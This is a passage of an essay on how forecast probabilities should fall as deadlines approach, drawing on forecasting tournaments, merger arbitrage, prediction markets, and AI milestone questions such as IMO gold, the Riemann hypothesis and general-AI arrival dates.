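In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues analysed more than 400,000 forecasts from the tournament's four years. They measured how often people changed a forecast, how large the changes were, and how often people re-entered the same number. The most accurate forecasters tended to make frequent, small changes, while less skilled ones tended to repeat their first number or make a few large revisions.

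Time decay would produce frequent, small changes. A forecaster who opens at 30% on a one-year question and updates monthly should take off two or three points each time. But small pieces of news would produce the same pattern, and these three measures do not distinguish the two causes. Two other findings suggest that time decay was not the main reason for the advantage. Forecasters who made small changes owed their edge to better opening forecasts, made before any time had passed. Those who updated often also looked up more information.

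Repeated forecasts are also hard to interpret, because leaving a probability unchanged is usually a mistake on a "by a date" question but can be correct on an "on a date" question. Comparing forecasts on the two kinds of question during weeks without news would come closer to isolating time decay.

### Takeovers that take too long

Participants in Atanasov and colleagues' study received gift certificates for taking part but were not paid for accuracy. Investors in company takeovers, by contrast, lose money if they misjudge how the passage of time affects a deal's chances. A takeover usually takes several months to a year to complete, and the target's shares trade below the offer price until then because the deal can fall through.

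In *No News is News*, Giglio and Shue (2013) studied more than 5,000 mergers from 1970 to 2010. The hazard rate of completion starts at zero, peaks around the twenty-fifth week after the announcement and returns to zero after about a year. The hazard rate of withdrawal hardly changes. A deal still open after forty-five weeks is therefore less likely to be completed than one still open after twenty, even if nobody has reported a problem.

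Average weekly returns rose and fell with the hazard rate of completion. If investors had fully allowed for changes in that rate, and the risk had stayed the same, returns would not have depended on the age of the deal. On cash deals, investors earned about 0.2% a week just after the announcement and more than 0.4% around week 25, after which the return dropped sharply. This would happen if investors expected too few completions when the hazard was high and too many when it was low. The beliefs that would explain the returns rise and fall with the true hazard but vary about 25% less, which means investors made roughly three quarters of the adjustment.

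Giglio and Shue tested several other explanations for the pattern in returns. They checked whether returns were higher in some weeks because the investment was riskier then, and found that neither exposure to the wider market nor the risk specific to each deal changed much with the deal's age. They also considered that large institutions often sell right after an announcement, which could depress the price until other buyers arrive, and that some traders might know more than others. Measures of trading conditions and unequal information changed almost entirely in the first two weeks, whereas the pattern in returns developed over months.

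After adjusting for standard risk factors, buying only in high-hazard weeks earned 0.64% a month on cash deals, while buying in low-hazard weeks lost 0.06%. The advantage was largest for small, thinly traded deals, where trading is expensive. Realistic trading costs pushed the profits towards zero, although a significant gap between the two strategies remained. The mistake can therefore persist partly because trading to correct it is too expensive.

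Giglio and Shue's investors underestimated how much the hazard rate changes, which is a different mistake from forgetting that less time remains. The study doesn't show that investors neglect deadlines. Giglio and Shue excluded offers with a known expiry date because they expected the meaning of passing time to be obvious there.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses sports and financial data to look for mistakes in updating more generally. When a forecaster updates correctly, the expected squared change in the forecast p equals the expected fall in uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p). In the data, beliefs moved too much long before the outcome and too little as it approached.

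Stale forecasts on "by a date" questions would produce the same pattern. If the event happens early, a forecast held at 30% jumps to 100%, a squared change of 0.49, while uncertainty falls by 0.21. If the deadline passes without the event, the forecast drops to zero, a squared change of 0.09 for the same fall in uncertainty. The paper's explanation is instead that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, and its data do not isolate the effect of time.

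### Reading a crowd's forecast

In March 2022, Scott Alexander was worried by a Metaculus forecast on whether Russia would take Kyiv by April. According to one of his readers, the forecast fell from 40% to 14% in eight days, starting with 26 days left. Under the constant-hazard rule, it would have fallen only to 30% over those eight days, so time alone explains only about 10 of the 26 points.

Another reader noted that the April forecast had more than halved in the week after 7 March, while a forecast for June had fallen only a little. With a constant hazard, that week should have lowered the April forecast by about a quarter and the June one by less than a tenth. A lag in the crowd's average, which Alexander suspected, would probably have affected both forecasts. The extra fall in the April forecast makes more sense if people had learned that the Russian army was slow but still thought it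 might succeed later.

*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested whether crowds update too slowly in general, using about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If a crowd reacts to news too slowly, a rise on one day should tend to be followed by another rise. On most questions, a rise tended to be followed by a fall instead, probably because forecasts from small crowds have random swings that then reverse. The questions with the most forecasters showed slight momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1 between one day's change and the next, but it was gone by the second day.

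This is mildly reassuring about how the crowd handles news, but the test can't detect missing time decay by itself, because a forecast that nobody lowers doesn't move and so shows no momentum. Proper time decay produces a long run of falls that can look like momentum, though on most long questions they are too small to distinguish from the noise.

A more useful test would compare forecasts with outcomes according to the time left. Suppose a crowd correctly starts at 30% on many one-year questions and never lowers its forecasts. If hazard rates are constant, the event will happen in only about 3% of the questions still open with a month to go, so forecasts that were accurate at the start of the year would by then be far too high.

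Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, asked whether the Venezuelan authorities would arrest or detain the opposition leader Juan Guaidó before 1 January 2021. They had last arrested him in January 2019, about a year before the question opened. A forecaster applied Laplace's rule, counting from that arrest, and found that the crowd's forecast fell more slowly than the rule's, and in jumps.

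The jumps fit a crowd whose members return only occasionally, though news could also cause them. The slow fall is weaker evidence of a mistake, because how fast a forecast should fall depends on how the forecaster expects the hazard to change. After a year without the event, the version of Laplace's rule that does not depend on the unit of time gives a 50% chance of the event in the next year. If six more months pass without it, the chance for the remaining six months is 25%. A forecaster who also started at 50% but was sure that the hazard was constant would then be at 29%, and one who expected the authorities to act late in the year would be higher.

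Platforms can limit the damage from users who do not return to update their forecasts. Metaculus counts only each user's latest forecast in its crowd forecast and gives more weight to recent ones. Users can change how long their forecasts last, and Metaculus emails them before an old one lapses. A lapsed forecast no longer counts towards the crowd forecast, and its owner scores zero until entering a new one.

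Letting a forecast lapse can raise or lower the forecaster's score. Metaculus gives a Peer score, which compares a forecaster with everyone else on the question, and a Baseline score, which compares the forecast with 50%. Higher is better for both. Suppose one user is still at 30% near the deadline, everyone else is at 3%, and the event does not happen. For that period, the stale forecast gets a Peer score of −33 and a Baseline score of +49. If it lapses, both scores are zero. If the user updates it to 3%, the scores are zero and +96. Automatic withdrawal therefore keeps the stale forecast out of the crowd's forecast, but the user still has to update it to get the best score.

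### Recent tests of markets and language models

Several studies from 2026 measure how accuracy changes with the time left, though none isolates time decay. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) compares prices with outcomes in sports prediction markets. The price of a bet on a single outcome behaves like a probability in the middle of a contract's life but not in the last few minutes, so anyone who reads these prices as forecasts has to allow for the time left. A losing team's chances fall as the time left to score runs out, so these markets involve some time decay, but the results combine it with the effects of goals and other news.

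*Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) examines how favorite-longshot bias, the tendency to price unlikely outcomes too high and likely ones too low, changes as daily temperature markets approach settlement. These are "on a date" questions, so the results provide little evidence about time decay.

For language models, the closest test is *TimeSeek* (2026), in which models with web access forecast the same markets at different stages. Compared with the market price, the models do worse late in a contract's life than early on. This could happen if they fail to lower their forecasts as the deadline nears. *TimeSeek* favours the explanation that market prices reflect late news sooner than the forecasts of a model that searches the web only occasionally, but its data cannot confirm this.

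Repeating the Assad experiment with language models would separate the two explanations better. A model can answer the three-month and six-month versions in separate sessions, with the same news and no memory of its other answer. Any difference between its forecasts must then come from the length of the window or from random variation, which repeated runs would average out.

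## Questions about AI milestones

The constant-hazard rule suits events that are about as likely in one month as in the next. For many AI milestones, the hazard rate rises over time because progress accumulates. If the best system falls just short of a milestone this month, its successor has a good chance of reaching it.

### A score on a trend

Suppose a question asks whether any AI system will score 85% on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, within twelve months. The best score is 40% and rises by about 5 points a month, so a forecaster expects it to reach 85% in month 9. The forecaster models the uncertainty in that date as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 months. The deadline is one standard deviation after the expected date, so the opening forecast is 84%.

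As in the debt-ceiling example, the forecaster has to divide by the probability that remains. Nine months without a crossing have ruled out half of the original probability. Of the remaining 50 percentage points, 34 fall before the deadline, so the updated forecast is 34/50, or 68%.

| | Opening | After 6 months | After 9 months | After 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 84% | 81% | 68% | 37% |
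| Constant-hazard rule | 84% | 60% | 37% | 14% |

In this example, the hazard rate rises from 0.25% in the first month to 11% in the seventh and 37% in the twelfth, so six months without a crossing would hardly be surprising.

The trend figures assume that the forecaster learns only that nobody has reached the threshold. Usually the latest score is public too, and it can raise or lower the forecast. If the score after six months is 70%, which is on schedule, the expected date is still month 9, but the forecaster is less uncertain about it. With a standard deviation of 2 months, the forecast rises to 93%. A score of 60% would mean a pace of 3.3 points a month and put the expected date in the middle of month 14, and the forecast would drop to 23%.

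Forecasters have often trusted such trends too little. A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity asked superforecasters and subject experts about AI benchmarks, among other things. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests, and experts gave 24.6%. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, individual forecasters did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend. Many of those questions concerned things that change slowly, which favours the algorithm. The participants were also too optimistic about green technology.

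A trend in benchmark scores also has to flatten as it nears 100%. In 2026 Metaculus users expected the highest score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, to be 96.5% by the end of the year, and they gave a one-in-four chance that it would exceed 98.3%. The record can't fall, so time decay affects only the chances of reaching scores above it. Each month without a new record should lower the chance of passing 98.3%.

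### A contest on a known date

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. The 2025 contest papers were on 15 and 16 July. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, had a market called *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*. It required an AI to achieve a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems under the students' time limits, with the result reported by 20 August. No AI could do this before 15 July, so a forecaster without news had no reason to lower the forecast before then. The constant-hazard rule would have lowered a forecast of 65% made a year before the reporting deadline to 10% by the first morning of the contest.

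The market stood at 65% during 2024, later reached 77%, and then fell to 51%. By the last weeks before the contest it was at 38%, when the rule would have given between 10% and 17%. Traders had news to react to. Leading language models had scored below 5% on the US olympiad that spring, though a newer one soon scored about 25%. One trader bet against gold after hearing an interview with the mathematician Terence Tao. The prices can't show whether some traders also lowered their estimates slightly because the deadline was nearer, which would have been a mistake.

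Other forecasters were more confident. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025) gave AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, a 70% chance of gold. General-purpose language models achieved the gold scores instead. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, and Google DeepMind (2025) followed two days later with a result certified by the contest's coordinators. Both models solved five of the six problems.

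In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold in at least one International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave at least 16%. AI was improving, so most of Christiano's 8% was for the 2025 contest from the start. If all four contests had offered the same chance, his forecast would have fallen to 2.1% after three without a gold. Google's systems scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024, just short of gold, which was a reason to raise the forecast for 2025.

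A question's wording determines whether the contest date matters. If a result on an earlier year's problems can count, the event can happen in any month. In *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, qumeric (2022) asked about the programming olympiad. The Metaculus crowd's median date was 28 November 2025, but the question resolved to 3 February 2025, months before that summer's contest.

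A question's wording can also keep an achievement from counting by the deadline. On the prediction market Polymarket, traders staked about $1 million on whether an AI would win IMO gold by the end of 2025. The rules, which Struct reproduces, relied on two separate AI competitions to show that an AI had won. Shares in Yes ended at a tenth of a cent despite the two gold-level scores in July, so a forecaster who looked only at AI's mathematical performance would have lost money.

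### Proofs without a schedule

The constant-hazard rule seems better suited to famous open problems, which have no contest date or score to follow. One example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* gave a 1% chance by the end of 2025, and the deadline passed without a proof. Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 5% in 2025 and 3% in 2026. Under the rule, a forecast falls from 5% to 3% once about 40% of the time has passed, so time alone could explain the change.

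On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude, so OpenAI could no longer be first. The earlier missed deadline had been a poor guide to 2026, because the hazard rate had risen sharply. Anthropic had already reported that an unreleased Claude model failed to prove the hypothesis but made progress on a related problem, raising the share of the relevant zeros proven to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

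Some forecasters had noticed that AI was getting closer to proving the Riemann hypothesis. In Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, the probability of "no proof" was 86% at one point and 75% later. Time alone should have raised it to 93% halfway through the window, so the news outweighed the effect of time.

However, few people expected a proof in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Metaculus date was in the 2040s in July and around 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that stale forecasts probably made the date later than the crowd really believed. He also shows an answer in which Claude put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. With a constant hazard, even the crowd's median date of 2035 implies a chance of about 0.9% for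 those 40 days, almost twenty times Claude's estimate.

Forecasters can also use the rule to check whether forecasts for different deadlines are consistent. After the Riemann proof, the market price for a solution to P versus NP before 2028 jumped from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The price for a verified solution before 2027, only 37 days away, was 16%. At that rate, the chance of a solution before 2028 would be 85%. If 50% is right for 2028, a constant hazard gives only 6% for the first 37 days. Mowshowitz considered the 16% too high. The two prices would be consistent if traders suspected that somebody already had a proof and was about to publish it.

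### Arrival dates that drift

Some questions ask when a milestone will arrive instead of whether it will arrive by a deadline. With a constant hazard rate of 7% a year, the median remaining wait is about ten years, however long people have already waited. Each year without the event therefore pushes the median date back by a year.

Metaculus has asked since 2020 when the first general AI system will arrive. Anthony (2020) wrote a version with a weaker standard, and another version sets a stronger one. During 2021 the forecast dates drifted later, as a constant hazard implies, but from early 2022 they moved sharply earlier. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported in 2023 that the forecast date for the weaker version was about 25 years earlier than it had been in early 2020. A line fitted to the forecasts from 2022 on showed the date moving 16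 years earlier per year, and extending that line would have put general AI on October 31, 2023.

From then on, the table uses the stronger version. The March 2026 figure comes from a copy kept by the Longterm Wiki, and the latest figure comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

| Date of forecast | Median arrival date | With a constant hazard since early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
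| Early 2025 | April 2030 | April 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | End of 2030 |
| Mid-March 2026 | September 2032 | Spring 2031 |
| Late 2026 | April 2030 | Early 2032 |

The forecast date is back where it was in early 2025, but it is now less than three and a half years away instead of about five. For the weaker version, forecasters gave a date of December 2026 in late 2024 and September 2027 in 2026. The date moved about nine months later over at least a year and a half, so forecasters offset around half of the expected delay or more.

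Yudkowsky saw the earlier drift as a sign of poor reasoning. In a Facebook post, he complained of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" in which a better reasoner had moved six years earlier. He wondered whether Metaculus users would do better if they predicted what their forecast would be in three years.

Gregory Lewis replied that rational forecasts often move in a predictable direction, even on questions without a deadline. For example, if a forecaster gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election, good news might raise this to 63% and bad news might lower it to 54%. For the average to stay at 60%, good news must be twice as likely as bad, so the forecast will usually rise. Seeing the crowd move towards one's own view is also weak evidence of forecasting better than the crowd. If ten events each have a 90% chance and nine of them happen, someone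 who says 99% will look wiser on those nine than a crowd that says 90%, but will have a worse average Brier score over all ten (0.098 against 0.090).

The rule that a forecast's expected change is zero applies to the probability of general AI by a fixed date, such as 2030. It doesn't apply to the median arrival date, which under a constant hazard moves later with every year that general AI doesn't arrive, even if the forecaster has made no mistake. Yudkowsky's complaint would therefore be easier to test with fixed-date probabilities.

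One reader defended part of the complaint by arguing that a steady drift is still evidence of slow updating, because slow updaters produce it more often. The reader guessed that such a drift is twice as likely if forecasters are slow, which would raise the probability that they are slow from one in two to two in three, but admitted that the ratio was made up. The low probabilities in the 2022 tournament also suggest that many forecasters underestimated AI. But during 2025 the forecast date slipped by three years before coming back, so anyone who had expected the earlier trend to continue would have been wrong for most of that year.

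### Expert surveys and long quiet records

Surveys of AI experts often ask for the probability of a milestone within ten years. Scoring the answers after seven years requires converting them to seven-year probabilities. One proposal assumed a constant hazard but inverted the formula for the yearly rate. The correct rate is −ln(1 − P) ÷ years, where P is the expert's probability and ln is the natural logarithm. For 30% within ten years, this gives 0.036 a year, or a 22% chance within seven. The inverted formula gives 28 a year, which makes the event practically certain within months.

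Even the correct formula can mislead when progress follows a trend. In the benchmark example, it would give a 60% chance of a crossing in the first six months, while the trend gives 16%. Experts also tend to answer differently depending on how a question is asked. A sample of ten milestones compared asking for the probability within a given number of years with asking for the year. Asking for the probability led to later forecasts for five milestones, led to earlier forecasts for two, and made no difference for three.

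Tom Davidson's 2021 report on "semi-informative priors" used the long absence of general AI as evidence. Davidson counted years from 1956, when AI research began as a field, and applied a version of Laplace's rule in which the forecaster chooses the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1 in 300, then after 64 years without success the chance for the next year is 1 in 364, and the chance of general AI between 2021 and 2036 is about 4%. Laplace's original rule would give 20%. Other versions counted research effort or computing power instead of years. Both were growing quickly, so each calendar year contained more trials than the last. Davidson's central estimate was 8% by 2036.

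The main objection to this method is that it ignores how close researchers have come. Sixty-four years without general AI lower the probability by the same amount whether today's systems can barely play chess or can prove famous theorems. Davidson offered the result as a starting point that forecasters should adjust for such evidence. The result also depends heavily on the chance assigned to the first year. Starting from 1 in 100 gives 9% by 2036, while starting from 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5%.

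### Events that nobody has announced

All these calculations assume that the event has not happened if no one has announced it, but AI laboratories often have unreleased models and results. When OpenAI announced its olympiad score in July 2025, it did not plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025).

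Suppose that laboratories take two months to check and announce a result, and that a question counts any result achieved by 31 December, even if the news comes later. The question opens at 30% on 1 January, when nobody has the result. Silence at the end of June shows only that nobody had it by the end of April. Eight months remain in which it could have happened or could still happen, so the forecast should be 21% instead of 16%. In general:

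p(t) = 1 − (1 − p0)^((time left + lag) ÷ whole window)

The forecast stays at 30% for the first two months, because no news could have arrived yet. It is still 5.8% at the deadline and reaches zero two months later.

If only announcements made by the deadline count, the forecaster can apply the ordinary time-decay rule to the announcements, provided that laboratories were already at work well before the question opened. In the last two months, however, any announcement that counts will be of a result that already exists, and people who know about such results have a large advantage. In December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th, and it released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them.

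Laboratories may also keep some results to themselves. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one has already reached a milestone, and a 60% chance that it would have announced this by now if it had. Without an announcement, the probability that it has reached the milestone falls from 20% to 9%. Epoch AI raised this problem before the 2025 olympiad, noting that Google might publish AlphaProof's results only if they were impressive.

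In the week or so before OpenAI announced its result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the market probability that an AI would win gold fell from about 50% to 26%, apparently because nobody had reported an attempt. Silence alone would justify this drop only if it were almost three times as likely without a gold score as with one. But the contest had only just taken place, and the organisers had asked companies to delay their announcements. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* adds that OpenAI's attempt was a small team's last-minute effort. Several days of silence were therefore likely even if an AI had won gold.

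A lack of news is better evidence against an event when the event is public. Nobody can release a product to the public in secret, so the lag in the formula is close to zero. On 23 July 2026, Polymarket traders gave a 4% chance that Anthropic would release a new Claude Opus model by the end of the month. Pythia's *What prediction markets did today* (2026) attributed the low price partly to the lack of the usual advance notice.

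The existence of a question can also be evidence about its answer. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* describes a market about the statement, opened by someone who already knew of it. Similarly, Claude's largest error on the Riemann question was failing to consider that someone might be asking about a proof within 40 days because one had already appeared.

Official recognition can add a much longer delay. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute is withholding the prize until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. A question about the proof could resolve in November 2026, while one about the prize may stay open for years. The prize forecast should now depend on how long mathematicians need to understand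 the proof rather than how hard the problem was to solve.
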